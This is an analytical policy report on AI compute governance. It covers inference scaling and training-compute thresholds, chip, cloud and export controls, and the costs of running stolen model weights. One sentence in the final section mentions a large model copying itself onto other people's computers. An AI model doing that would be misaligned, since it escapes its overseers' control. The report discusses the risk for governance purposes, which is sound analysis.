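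Researchers disagree about how much harm follows when an open model reaches such a level. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits warnings that a model like Mythos Preview would be a disaster in the wrong hands. GLM-5.3 had crossed that threshold, but a month after its release Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert argued that open release speeds up an existing problem without creating a new kind of risk, and that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, Lambert still largely held this view but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Neither the quiet month nor the wave of flaws settles the question, because nobody has shown how much open models contributed to either.

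### Waiting or running slowly

Waiting takes no skill or equipment. But if a large open model can already do the task, running it slowly is usually faster than waiting, unless the run would take months. By the earlier estimate, a desktop with an RTX 5090 would take about 50 hours to process 100 million tokens with GLM-5.2. Its owner would have to wait four or five months for a model of similar ability that fits on the card.

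The larger model also has to be enough better to justify the delay, and it isn't always. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which the same desktop runs at 8.9 tokens a second, scored 146.1 on Epoch AI's index in its hosted form. The 35-billion-weight model from the same family scored 144.9 and fits entirely on the card. If these scores are a fair guide, running the larger model from a disk gains almost nothing. If benchmarks overstate small models' abilities, the gain is larger than the scores suggest, especially on long tasks. Kimi K2.6 scored almost seven points higher than the small Qwen model, so the delay is easier to justify for Kimi.

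When only closed models can do a task, slow hardware doesn't help, and the choice is between waiting for better open models and running an existing one for longer. In the Lyptus study, raising the token budget from 2 million to 10 million lengthened the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete from 3.1 hours to 10.5. If task length doubles every 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress. An open model that gained equally from extra tokens could more than make up its lag behind a closed model running on the smaller budget.

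AISI's tests suggest that open models may not gain as much from larger token budgets. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones until step 11 and then stalled, even with 100 million tokens. On the narrow tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens didn't change which closed models it matched. Kimi K3, which came a month later, completed six more steps with the same token budget, but it is too large for almost any private machine. So a larger budget is worth trying first on tasks just beyond a model's reach, but once the model stalls, its user has to wait for a better one.

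The earlier limit on how long a run can take and still be worth starting also applies to someone who never buys a new machine. If better algorithms cut the computation a task needs by a factor of three each year, the limit is 1/ln 3 years, or about 11 months.

Waiting sets attackers back more in cybersecurity than in biology. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and in software they can use it to find and fix flaws. Anthropic's selected partners found more than 10,000 flaws with Mythos Preview before open models caught up. An attacker who waits six months for the same ability will have fewer easy targets. Biology has no equivalent of a software update, so advice that would help someone make a pathogen today would mostly still work a year later, when a model on a home computer could give it.

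## Do limits on training compute still catch dangerous models?

Limits on training compute still catch the largest models, but a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP misses many models that a small group could run itself. This is partly because running a model for longer can raise it to roughly the level of one trained with ten times as much compute. Better training methods matter at least as much, because they let developers reach a given level with less training compute.

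### Thresholds in force and proposed

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce risks to society at large and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ but notes that the Act contains no formula for changing it.

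California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish safety information and report critical incidents, but the strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An earlier draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill lists this increase and the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the concessions to opponents.

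New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to the think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high thresholds in American bills to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The next administration revoked the order. Congress had not passed a comprehensive law of its own as of September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

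The governance team at MIRI proposes much lower thresholds as part of an international agreement that would stop companies from building superintelligence until they know how to make it safe. The agreement would require approval and oversight for training runs above 10²² FLOP and prohibit runs above 10²⁴. It would also prohibit post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³. Other proposals are less strict. Of the four that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists with specific figures, two would monitor training from 10²⁵ FLOP and prohibit it only above 10²⁷.

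The table's last column shows how long ten of the workstation cards described earlier would take to reach each threshold at the efficiency of the Pluralis run.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Rule or proposal | What applies above it | Time for ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI's proposal | Approval and oversight | 3 months |
| 10²³ | MIRI's proposal | Ban on post-training | 2.6 years |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's proposal | Ban on training | 26 years |
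| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Risk assessment and incident reports | 260 years |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | Published safety information and incident reports | 2,600 years |

MIRI's agreement would have required approval for the Pluralis run, at 3 × 10²² FLOP, and would have banned the 535-billion-weight Marin run, planned at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Yet the Marin run is below the European threshold.

### Why regulators chose training compute

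*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues for regulating by compute because it is objective, easy to quantify and allows early intervention. Developers have to reserve chips for a large training run, so they know roughly how much compute it will use before there is a model to test for dangerous abilities. Compute also used to be a good guide to ability. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a period when a few very long computations at a few large laboratories defined the frontier. A compute threshold could then single out the few potentially dangerous models and leave the great majority alone.

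Measuring training compute is less reliable than it sounds, because regulators depend on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that neither the European nor the American rules included an independent technical way to check the figures. Legal researchers have also found ways a capable model could fall outside the thresholds.

A bigger problem is that the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut it threefold a year, which compounds to a factor of about 13 between August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, and December 2026. A model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2024 would need about 8 × 10²³ by December 2026, well below the threshold, even without any extra inference.

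Models that run well on cheap machines are especially likely to fall below 10²⁵ operations. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so a developer can train a model with few active parameters on much more text before reaching the threshold. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, reaches it after 16 trillion tokens. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which a desktop can run at a useful speed because it has only 17 billion active parameters, would reach it after 98 trillion. For comparison, the plan for the Marin model works out to about 20 trillion tokens.

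Even some leading closed models may fall below California's threshold. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that this figure includes reinforcement learning and calls the news bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more. If so, SB 53 still covers Anthropic as a company, but the report it requires for each new frontier model would not be required for Anthropic's smaller models.

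### Raising a model above the threshold at run time

Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* argues that extra inference could break the whole approach. It uses a rule of thumb in which each order of magnitude of extra inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of training:

effective training compute = training compute × (increase in inference)^0.7

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, and a user runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. By this formula, it would perform like a model trained with about 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than sixty times the threshold, although its weights haven't changed.

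Nobody could afford such an increase on every request, but a dangerous use may involve only one task. The law regulates the developer, not the person who decides how long to run the model. A developer can limit how much inference customers use on its own service, but it loses that control once it releases the weights. Ord acknowledged that the gains from extra inference plateau for now, but expected research to keep raising the plateaus. The essay suggested that deep research, the tool OpenAI released in early 2025, might already outperform a model pre-trained with 10²⁶ FLOP while technically staying below that threshold.

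Adding inference compute to training compute does not fix these limits, because extra inference can make a large difference to a single task and hardly change the total. Writing 100 million tokens with Kimi K3 takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or two millionths of the European threshold. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. If their model had as many active parameters as Kimi K3, the writing took roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.3% of the threshold.

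Ellis-Mohr and colleagues therefore suggest a weighted sum of logarithms:

a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

Ord's rule of thumb has the same form, with a = 1 and b = 0.7. A sum like this accounts for extra inference, but a regulator would have to choose the weights, which differ between tasks, and decide whose inference to count. The same model would be below the threshold for someone who asks it short questions and above it for someone who runs it for a month. Ord objects that this rule would regulate dangerous uses, which is harder than regulating dangerous objects, as the present rules do.

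Ord also considered a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose developers have trained them to benefit from long reasoning. It would at least apply to the model rather than to each use. But such training has become standard for leading models since late 2024, so this would come close to lowering the threshold for everyone.

### "The Inference Gap"

*The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, extends the criticism of thresholds to safety tests and audits. It identifies three gaps and proposes a remedy for each.

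| Gap | What goes wrong | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold decoupling | A model below the threshold reaches frontier ability through extra inference | Developers declare the largest reasoning budget that users can set for each call |
| Evaluation staleness | Tests at a fixed budget miss what the model can do with a larger one | Testers run dangerous-capability tests at the largest budget available in deployment |
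| Reasoning opacity | Auditors can't see the model's reasoning, or can't trust what they see | Companies log full reasoning in high-risk uses and show it to auditors on request |

The paper's main example of the first gap is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. This shows that a model below the European threshold could match a leading one. It is weaker evidence that inference made the difference, because o1 also reasoned at length and DeepSeek may have trained its model more efficiently. Caparelli Piochi also cites small models that beat models fourteen times larger by reasoning for longer, but the larger models ran at their standard settings.

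The case for the second gap is much better. In the AISI cyber tests described earlier, models solved some tasks only with the larger token budgets. Testing at several budgets is also cheap compared with training. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run on its ranges with Claude Opus 4.6 at $85, so ten attempts would cost $850.

These remedies are less effective against people who run models on their own machines. A declared budget works when a company controls the service. For open-weight models, Caparelli Piochi asks only for a disclosure in the document that accompanies the model, which doesn't limit anyone who downloads it. Logging has the same weakness, and the logged reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. We also learn little about agents from a limit on each call, since they may make hundreds of calls for one task. The most useful remedy for an open model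 is therefore to test it with large budgets before release, because nobody can take the weights back afterwards.

### How far below 10²⁵ could a model start?

In the main reply to Ord, an analysis for MIRI, Ruiloba Portilla argues that inference is an inefficient substitute for training and that plateaus limit how much training it can replace. Ruiloba Portilla gives a rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute to replace one of training compute. This matches the figure of about 0.7 in Ord's formula (1 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.7), so the two differ only in the argument about plateaus.

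Ruiloba Portilla's token counts seem to cover a full run of GPQA-Diamond, a science test with 198 questions. If each question was asked once, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed about 560 tokens per question to score 70%, and those trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed about 8,100. At GLM-5.2's price of $4.40 per million output tokens, each question would cost about 0.25 cents with the first group of models and 3.6 cents with the second.

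The next table extends the calculation to lower levels of training compute and to a long task that costs $20 with a model at the threshold, about the price of 100 million tokens of GLM-5.2. It assumes that each tenfold cut in training compute multiplies the cost by 5 to 25. The lower factor accounts for smaller models doing less arithmetic per token, and the higher one comes from the published rate of 1.4 (10^1.4 ≈ 25).

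| Training compute (FLOP) | Increase in cost | Short answer | Long task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | none | 0.25 cents | $20 |
| 10²⁴ | 5 to 25 times | 1 to 6 cents | $100 to $500 |
| 10²³ | 25 to 630 times | 6 cents to $1.60 | $500 to $12,600 |
| 10²² | 125 to 16,000 times | 30 cents to $40 | $2,500 to $320,000 |

By these figures, a small group could easily afford to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. It could also use its own machine and wait longer. A run that takes the desktop 16 to 20 hours would take 17 to 21 days if it were 25 times as long, and less if the smaller model generates text faster.

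The two lower rows are much less certain, because the experiments described earlier mostly support replacing only one order of magnitude of training compute with inference. Villalobos and Atkinson thought it possible to replace three where answers are easy to check, but this would take six orders of magnitude more inference. With that much inference, the long task would cost $20 million instead of $2,500 to $320,000.

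Ord's example, in which a model rises from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, therefore goes beyond most of the evidence. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the results "slightly undermine" it. "Slightly" seems right, because the analysis leaves out repeated attempts with a checker, the method most likely to make use of a 10,000-fold increase.

To catch every model that a patient user could raise to the level of one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold should therefore be near 10²⁴ FLOP. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, they produce the same tenfold gain in about two years. Unlike the gain from extra inference, this gain grows every year, so a regulator who allowed only for inference would soon have to lower the threshold again.

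### Long runs as training data

Extra inference can also improve the model itself. A developer lets a model work on problems for a long time, keeps its best answers, and trains a new model of the same size to produce similar answers quickly. Ord calls these two steps amplification and distillation. The new model then works on harder problems, and the cycle repeats.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. In each round it played 25,000 games against itself, using search to choose its moves, and then trained its network to predict those moves. Within 72 hours it could win 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185 with search. The network alone still reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional, because training had given it part of the benefit of a long search.

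If the same process worked for language models, the costs in the previous table would no longer protect anyone. The developer would pay for the long runs once, and every user would get the better answers at normal speed. If the developer released the weights, people could run the improved model on the same cheap machines as before.

Ruiloba Portilla finds the preconditions in place but no direct evidence of the loop. Developers increasingly choose small models trained on a lot of data, and these models can generate new training data cheaply. The cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's main set of tests has also fallen, by a median of 73-fold a year. That figure is shaky, because weighting the trends by their precision gives 32,000-fold, and leaving out one group of scores, distorted by OpenAI's expensive o1, gives 27-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found only a five- to tenfold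 fall on other tests. By all these estimates, generating long chains of reasoning is getting much cheaper, but public data can't show whether companies have the loop running.

The loop might also stall. Go has an exact rule for who has won, while most work outside mathematics and programming has nothing comparable. Ord warned that the process might level off quickly or need a larger model in each round. Ruiloba Portilla cites research by Huang and colleagues that found models below a critical size never learn rare, complex tasks, however much data they get. A loop that keeps the model small could run into that limit.

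Compute thresholds can cover this route better than they cover long runs by users, because the developer does the work before release. The AI Act's recitals count the generation of synthetic data towards training compute. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates ten trillion tokens, and the developer trains it on the best trillion. Generating the tokens takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the training takes 6 × 10²³, so four such rounds would pass the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ even without counting the original training. The training in the first round alone would be six times the limit for post-training in MIRI's proposal. A model with 10 billion active parameters would need a tenth as much compute per round, and could go through nearly forty rounds before they alone reached the European threshold.

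Ord read the AI Act as requiring oversight only once a model is deployed, and worried that a company could therefore use such a loop to build much stronger models without outsiders knowing. Ansari cites a legal analysis which found that the Act also covers systems a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions. But Ansari adds that nobody has worked out how the Act's duties for these systems would apply to inference.

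### Thresholds as a first filter

Few critics want to abolish compute thresholds. Ansari's review of the literature concludes that they remain useful for picking out models that need a closer look, but aren't a complete system of rules. In work that Ansari cites, Sara Hooker goes further and argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is too unstable to rely on. But a first filter only needs that relationship to be good enough that few dangerous models go unexamined. Tests with large token budgets can then identify which models above the threshold are dangerous.

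The right compute threshold depends on its purpose. If regulators want to watch the most capable models, the threshold should rise as companies use more compute, which would support moving it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. But if they want to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, it should fall by about a factor of ten every two years at the current rate of progress. The second purpose matters for the small actors considered here, so raising the threshold would make it less useful for catching their models.

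Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP would cover many more developers, most of them with harmless models, because a hundred data-centre chips could complete a run of that size in about ten months. That is easier to justify if crossing the threshold leads only to a report and some tests. MIRI's proposal would ban such runs altogether, so covering harmless models would do much more harm.

Limits based on a measure of the model itself could account for better training methods. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic and published the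 company's own figures, but warned of drawbacks. Two models trained with the same compute can have different losses, so pretraining loss would reflect improvements in pretraining that a FLOP count doesn't. But it is measured before reinforcement learning, so it would leave out much of the gain from long reasoning that worries Ord.

California is considering rules that depend less on any single threshold. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that the choice of which companies SB 53 should cover is one of the design choices that will shape how the state manages risks for years. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. If "all" includes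 companies whose models stay below 10²⁶ FLOP, that threshold would mainly determine which companies face the stricter duties.

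## Can controls on chips, cloud services and model use fill the gap?

Controls on chips and cloud services can limit how many copies of a capable model someone runs, but they do little to stop a person from running a downloaded model on their own machine for a single task.

### What hardware still decides

Once a model is available, hardware determines how many copies someone can run, how fast each copy works and how many people they can serve. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) explains how extra thinking reduces the number of copies. A company that has just trained a frontier model can use the same chips to run it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that this would allow "millions" of copies. If the model needs 100 times as much inference compute to reach the same ability, the company can run only a hundredth as many copies, or the same number at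 a hundredth of the speed.

A shortage of chips therefore hinders mass use and frontier research far more than it hinders a single slow task. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem each generated 41 tokens a second on average, or 410,000 together. The desktop described earlier generates 8.9 tokens a second with Qwen3.5, which makes it about five times slower than one of those agents but 46,000 times slower than all of them together.

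If chip controls cut an actor's hardware to a tenth, a fraud operation that talks to 10,000 people at once could talk to only 1,000, and a research group could test only a tenth as many ideas in a year. But a simulated attack that took the desktop 16 to 20 hours would take about a week, which matters little if there is no deadline. Ord makes a similar point about chemical and biological weapons. Someone who wants good answers to a few questions doesn't need to run a model at scale, and extra inference lets more models give those answers.

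### Wider access and higher performance

Pilz and colleagues describe how abilities spread with a simple model. A developer spends i dollars on hardware, which buys f_h(i) operations, and training methods turn those operations into a level of performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions rise over time because hardware gets cheaper and methods improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. This fall in price is the access effect mentioned in the first section. Because of the performance effect, the biggest spenders reach a new ability first and have moved on to something better by the time an individual can afford it.

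The model can also give a rough length for the delay. If a dollar buys G times as much effective computation each year, an actor with 1/R of the leader's budget reaches the leader's present level after

ln R / ln G years

Epoch AI uses improvement rates of threefold a year for methods and 35% a year for hardware, which make G about 4. An actor with a thousandth of the leader's budget would then be five years behind, and one with a millionth, ten years. The true delay may be longer, because leading companies now publish few of their methods.

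These delays apply only to people who train their own models. When a developer releases a model's weights, others can use the model without that delay, which is why open models trail the frontier by months instead of years. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge this exception. Restricting the chips that small actors buy would mostly slow training that they don't need to do.

Some dangerous models may also need little compute. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed in the same year. Pilz and colleagues suggest that similar specialised tools could help someone develop biological weapons, and oversight of large clusters would miss these tools.

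### Export controls

The next table shows what four kinds of control would do directly about each of the small actors considered here.

| Control | Person with a laptop | Small group with a workstation | Group renting cloud machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | No effect in most countries | No effect in most countries | Restrict only large-scale use by companies from certain countries |
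| Customer checks | No effect | No effect | Reveal identity and spending, and also requests if the provider hosts the model |
| Register of large clusters | No effect | No effect | Reveals the data centre and its owner |
| Ban on large unmonitored clusters | No effect | No effect on ten cards | Moves large jobs to monitored data centres |

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, says in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that exporters need a licence even if the company's buying office is in another country.

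Until recently, such companies could rent the chips they weren't allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to these companies. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers. The rule also requires licences for most chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

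"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At the useful speed assumed in the first section, they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 38 days and one of 10²⁵ FLOP in just over a year. Ten of the workstation cards described earlier together score about 80,000, less than 1% of the threshold.

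A person in New York or Berlin can still buy a graphics card, but export controls may affect that person indirectly by slowing the Chinese companies that release many of the best open models. If training methods improve threefold a year, halving a developer's compute delays it by ln 2/ln 3 years, or about seven and a half months. That would more than double the present lag of about six months. The real delay would probably be shorter, because developers can learn from the outputs of stronger models and companies outside China release open models too.

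American policy has not consistently aimed at such a delay. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 and began to consider exports to China case by case. The November rule tightened access again, but it also formally ended the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework included export controls on the weights of some closed models, but the government never enforced it.

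### Checks on cloud customers

When a group rents machines, the supplier can ask who they are. Pilz and colleagues note that a few cloud providers probably own a large share of all AI compute. They propose that these companies check customers' identities, look for suspicious activity and develop ways to shut down a harmful model quickly. Cloud companies have cut off customers before. Amazon, for example, stopped hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

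How much a provider can learn about a customer's activity depends on what it sells. A company that hosts a model receives every request and produces every answer, so it can screen both. A company that rents out bare machines knows the customer's name, payments and hours of use, but it doesn't normally know what the customer's software does.

The size of an inference job is a poor guide to which customers deserve attention. Ansari points out that identity checks for training involve a few large customers with long jobs, while inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many sent by programs. By the earlier estimate, 100 million tokens of GLM-5.2 cost about $21. An identity check with a threshold low enough to cover that job would apply to almost every customer.

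Even for large customers, the law may rely on voluntary reports. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June. The bill would allow, but not require, cloud companies to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

Customer checks once looked more promising. Soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model, Leicht predicted in *The Politics of Inference Scaling* that long reasoning would help prevent misuse for a while, because only a few services could afford to run the best models and they had good reasons to refuse criminals. Leicht expected this benefit to end as costs fell, and worried that lawmakers would exempt open models in the meantime. Costs did fall, and the companies that now host open models refuse few requests.

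Better screening by those companies would still help. A determined person could run the same model at home, but only at a home computer's speed. That would make it much harder to carry out live intrusions or to attack people who update their software quickly.

### Registers and limits on pooled hardware

A register of large chip clusters would show regulators who owns the clusters and where someone might train a frontier model or run thousands of agents. Regulators would also need inspections or reports from the owners to learn what the clusters are used for.

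MIRI's proposed international agreement goes further and would allow clusters more powerful than sixteen H100s only in monitored facilities. At the same useful speed as before, sixteen H100s would need 18 days for a training run of 10²² FLOP and five years for one of 10²⁴. The cluster limit supports MIRI's proposed ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, because a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would take years to exceed that threshold.

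The same limit allows enough hardware to run very large models. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, more than twice what the trillion-weight Kimi K2.6 needs, so their owner could run it at data-centre speed. The small group's ten workstation cards together have about the peak speed of five H100s, so they would also fall below the limit.

An agreement could count computers that work together over the internet as one cluster. The Pluralis network, which trained a model largely on consumer cards, had a peak speed equal to about 37 H100s and would then exceed MIRI's limit. A project like that is easy to find because it recruits strangers in public. But inspectors could not visit it as they would a data centre, and stopping it would mean dealing with dozens of owners, possibly in many countries.

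### What it would take to cover home computers

A register that included the desktop would have to cover gaming cards, which people buy by the tens of millions each year, and one that included Li's MacBook Air would have to cover ordinary laptops. Regulators would learn almost nothing from a list of owners, since nearly all of them use their machines for games, video or office work. To learn more, regulators would need each computer to report what it was doing, and the machines already in people's homes have no reliable way to do that.

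False alarms would be a serious problem even with good technology. Suppose ten people out of ten million misuse their machines, and the monitoring identifies all ten but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other owners. The police would have to investigate about 10,000 innocent people along with the ten guilty ones, and each investigation might mean searching a private computer.

Monitoring raises privacy problems even on companies' own servers. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance, and considers it unresolved whether laws such as the EU's data protection rules allow enough monitoring for effective enforcement. Leicht adds that governments rarely give up such powers, so a measure that works for only a few years could lead to permanent surveillance. It would also make little sense to start by monitoring home computers while hosting companies run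 the same open models for almost anyone.

### "Beyond Training"

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari lists twenty measures that could apply when someone runs a model, and rates how ready each one is. The ratings rely mainly on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. When the evidence was unclear, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. A second person independently rated seven of the measures, agreed with Ansari on five and rated the other two one step more cautiously.

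| Type of measure | Examples | Rated deployable now | When the model runs on a private machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Counting tokens, identifying customers | 4 of 6 | No provider receives the records |
| Verification | Signing an agent's actions, reporting test results | 4 of 7 | The owner can leave it out |
| Enforcement | Filtering answers, limiting use, suspending accounts | 7 of 7 | The owner can remove it |

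"Deployable" means that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology. It may still fail against a capable opponent. Some other measures are far from ready. For example, a company could in principle attach a mathematical proof to an answer to show that a particular model produced it, but generating such proofs for large models takes far too much computation.

Ansari also rated each measure against four kinds of opponent: developers, companies or states that run models, users, and people who retrain models. Thirteen of the twenty measures are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user with moderate resources, and three against a user that is a state. None is adequate against a state that runs models on its own servers. Someone who retrains a model can remove its built-in safeguards, but a separate filter or an account suspension still works if the model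 stays on the provider's platform.

All seven enforcement measures are rated adequate against an operator with few resources, but those ratings come from commercial services, and Ansari treats private machines as a limit on what they cover. A person with an open model and a slow computer can escape the measures the same way states can, by running the model outside the platforms that count, filter and limit requests.

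Ansari finds no shared way to monitor such private use and relies on hardware controls instead. But practical hardware controls apply to large clusters or large customers, so neither approach covers home computers.

### Defence during the lag

Pilz and colleagues support oversight of large computing clusters and investment in defence. They argue that the most dangerous abilities appear first in models from the companies that spend the most, so regulating these companies can address the worst risks "at least for a time". They say society should use that time to prepare for when many people have the same abilities. Society may lose this chance if a developer doesn't notice a dangerous ability, so they want governments to require thorough testing and sharing of results.

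In cybersecurity, defenders with data centres keep an advantage even after attackers get an equally good model, because the defenders can run many more copies. Suppose a search for flaws in one program takes 100 million tokens. By the earlier estimates, the desktop would need about 20 years for 10,000 such searches. Ten thousand agents as fast as OpenAI's could write the output for all of them in under two and a half hours, not counting the time to read the input, so the defenders could search almost every program before an attacker using the desktop reached it.

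Repairs depend more on software maintainers and the owners of affected machines than on chips, so early access to frontier models is most useful to defenders who also have the staff to fix the flaws they find. The head start that Anthropic gave its partners with Mythos Preview lasted about five months.

In biology, the most useful controls apply to materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Pilz and colleagues argue that such screening, along with controls on laboratory equipment, could stop someone from making a pathogen even if the necessary knowledge were widely available. Someone who runs a model for longer still needs the materials. But a few careless suppliers could undo much of the benefit, so screening has to be close to universal.

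Defence also has drawbacks. Pilz and colleagues note that an AI system that protects a network may need access to sensitive data and permission to act without waiting for human approval. Protecting people from manipulation by AI might require reading their private messages.

The case for moving effort from chip controls to defence is strongest in software, where defenders can make the most use of the delay. In other fields, a better model may not help defenders enough. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. If an ability favours attackers that strongly, they say, governments may have to restrict its development and spread, or developers may have to pause together. A pause works only while few actors have the ability, so it has to come before anyone releases the weights.

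## How useful are stolen model weights to a thief with little hardware?

Stolen weights are useful to a thief who has a single task and some time, because it costs only about $1,000 to rent enough hardware to run even a very large model once. A lack of hardware is an obstacle for a thief who wants to run thousands of copies at once, and for a large model that tries to copy itself to other people's computers.

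### Does heavy inference make theft pointless?

A thief with a closed model's weights can run it without the filters, account checks and usage records described in the previous section. Ord argued in a February 2025 Forethought essay that stealing the weights matters less if a model needs a lot of inference to do well. He imagined training compute staying at GPT-4's level while companies use 100 times as much inference per task. The thief would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold a year, and would still have to pay for all the inference. For anyone who uses the model as heavily as a leading company's customers do, inference would cost far more than the training did.

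Suppose that training costs C, running the model costs c per task, and the thief has N tasks. By not paying for training, the thief saves a share

C / (C + N × c)

of the total cost. If C is $500 million and c is $100, theft saves half the cost of doing five million tasks. If each task needs 100 times as much inference, theft saves half the cost at only 50,000 tasks, so the file is worth less to someone who wants to run a large service. But for a single task, even one that costs $10,000, theft saves 99.998%.

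In October 2025, the research organisation GovAI published Ord's revised version of the February essay. Ord had originally claimed that rapid growth in inference would lower the importance of securing weights, but now wrote that it would only "somewhat lower" it. Ord also added the exception from the previous section, for people who need good answers to only a few questions. More models are useful to a thief with such needs, so companies have more models to protect.

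Both versions are about a future in which training compute grows slowly or not at all. If companies keep improving their models through training, the newest weights remain worth stealing, because extra inference on older models can't fully replace them. In AISI's cyber tests, for instance, larger token budgets did not bring older models up to the level of newer ones.

A small group could never have trained the stolen model itself, so its gain from the theft is whatever that model can do that the best open model can't, rather than the saving on training. At open models' present lag, that advantage lasts about six months.

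### Running a model as large as Mythos

In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Lambert's Interconnects post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* estimated what it would take to run an open model of that size. Lambert put leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 at 3 to 5 trillion weights, and guessed that Mythos, which cost five times as much to use as Opus, was about twice as large. A model with 8 trillion weights would need something like 100 H100s, at about $10,000 a day, and might still be slow. The numbers were only a rough guide, but Lambert concluded that far fewer people could run such a model than could download it.

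*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), treats hardware as a much smaller obstacle. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which the thief might be able to infer from the weights, and compute for inference. RAND put the cost of that compute at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, 100 million tokens cost less than $500. Lambert adds a third requirement, the tools and software around a model, and a thief without Anthropic's own software might get less out of Mythos.

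The two estimates differ mainly because Lambert gives a price per day and RAND a price per token. A hundred chips are expensive to rent for long, but a thief with one task can return them after a few hours.

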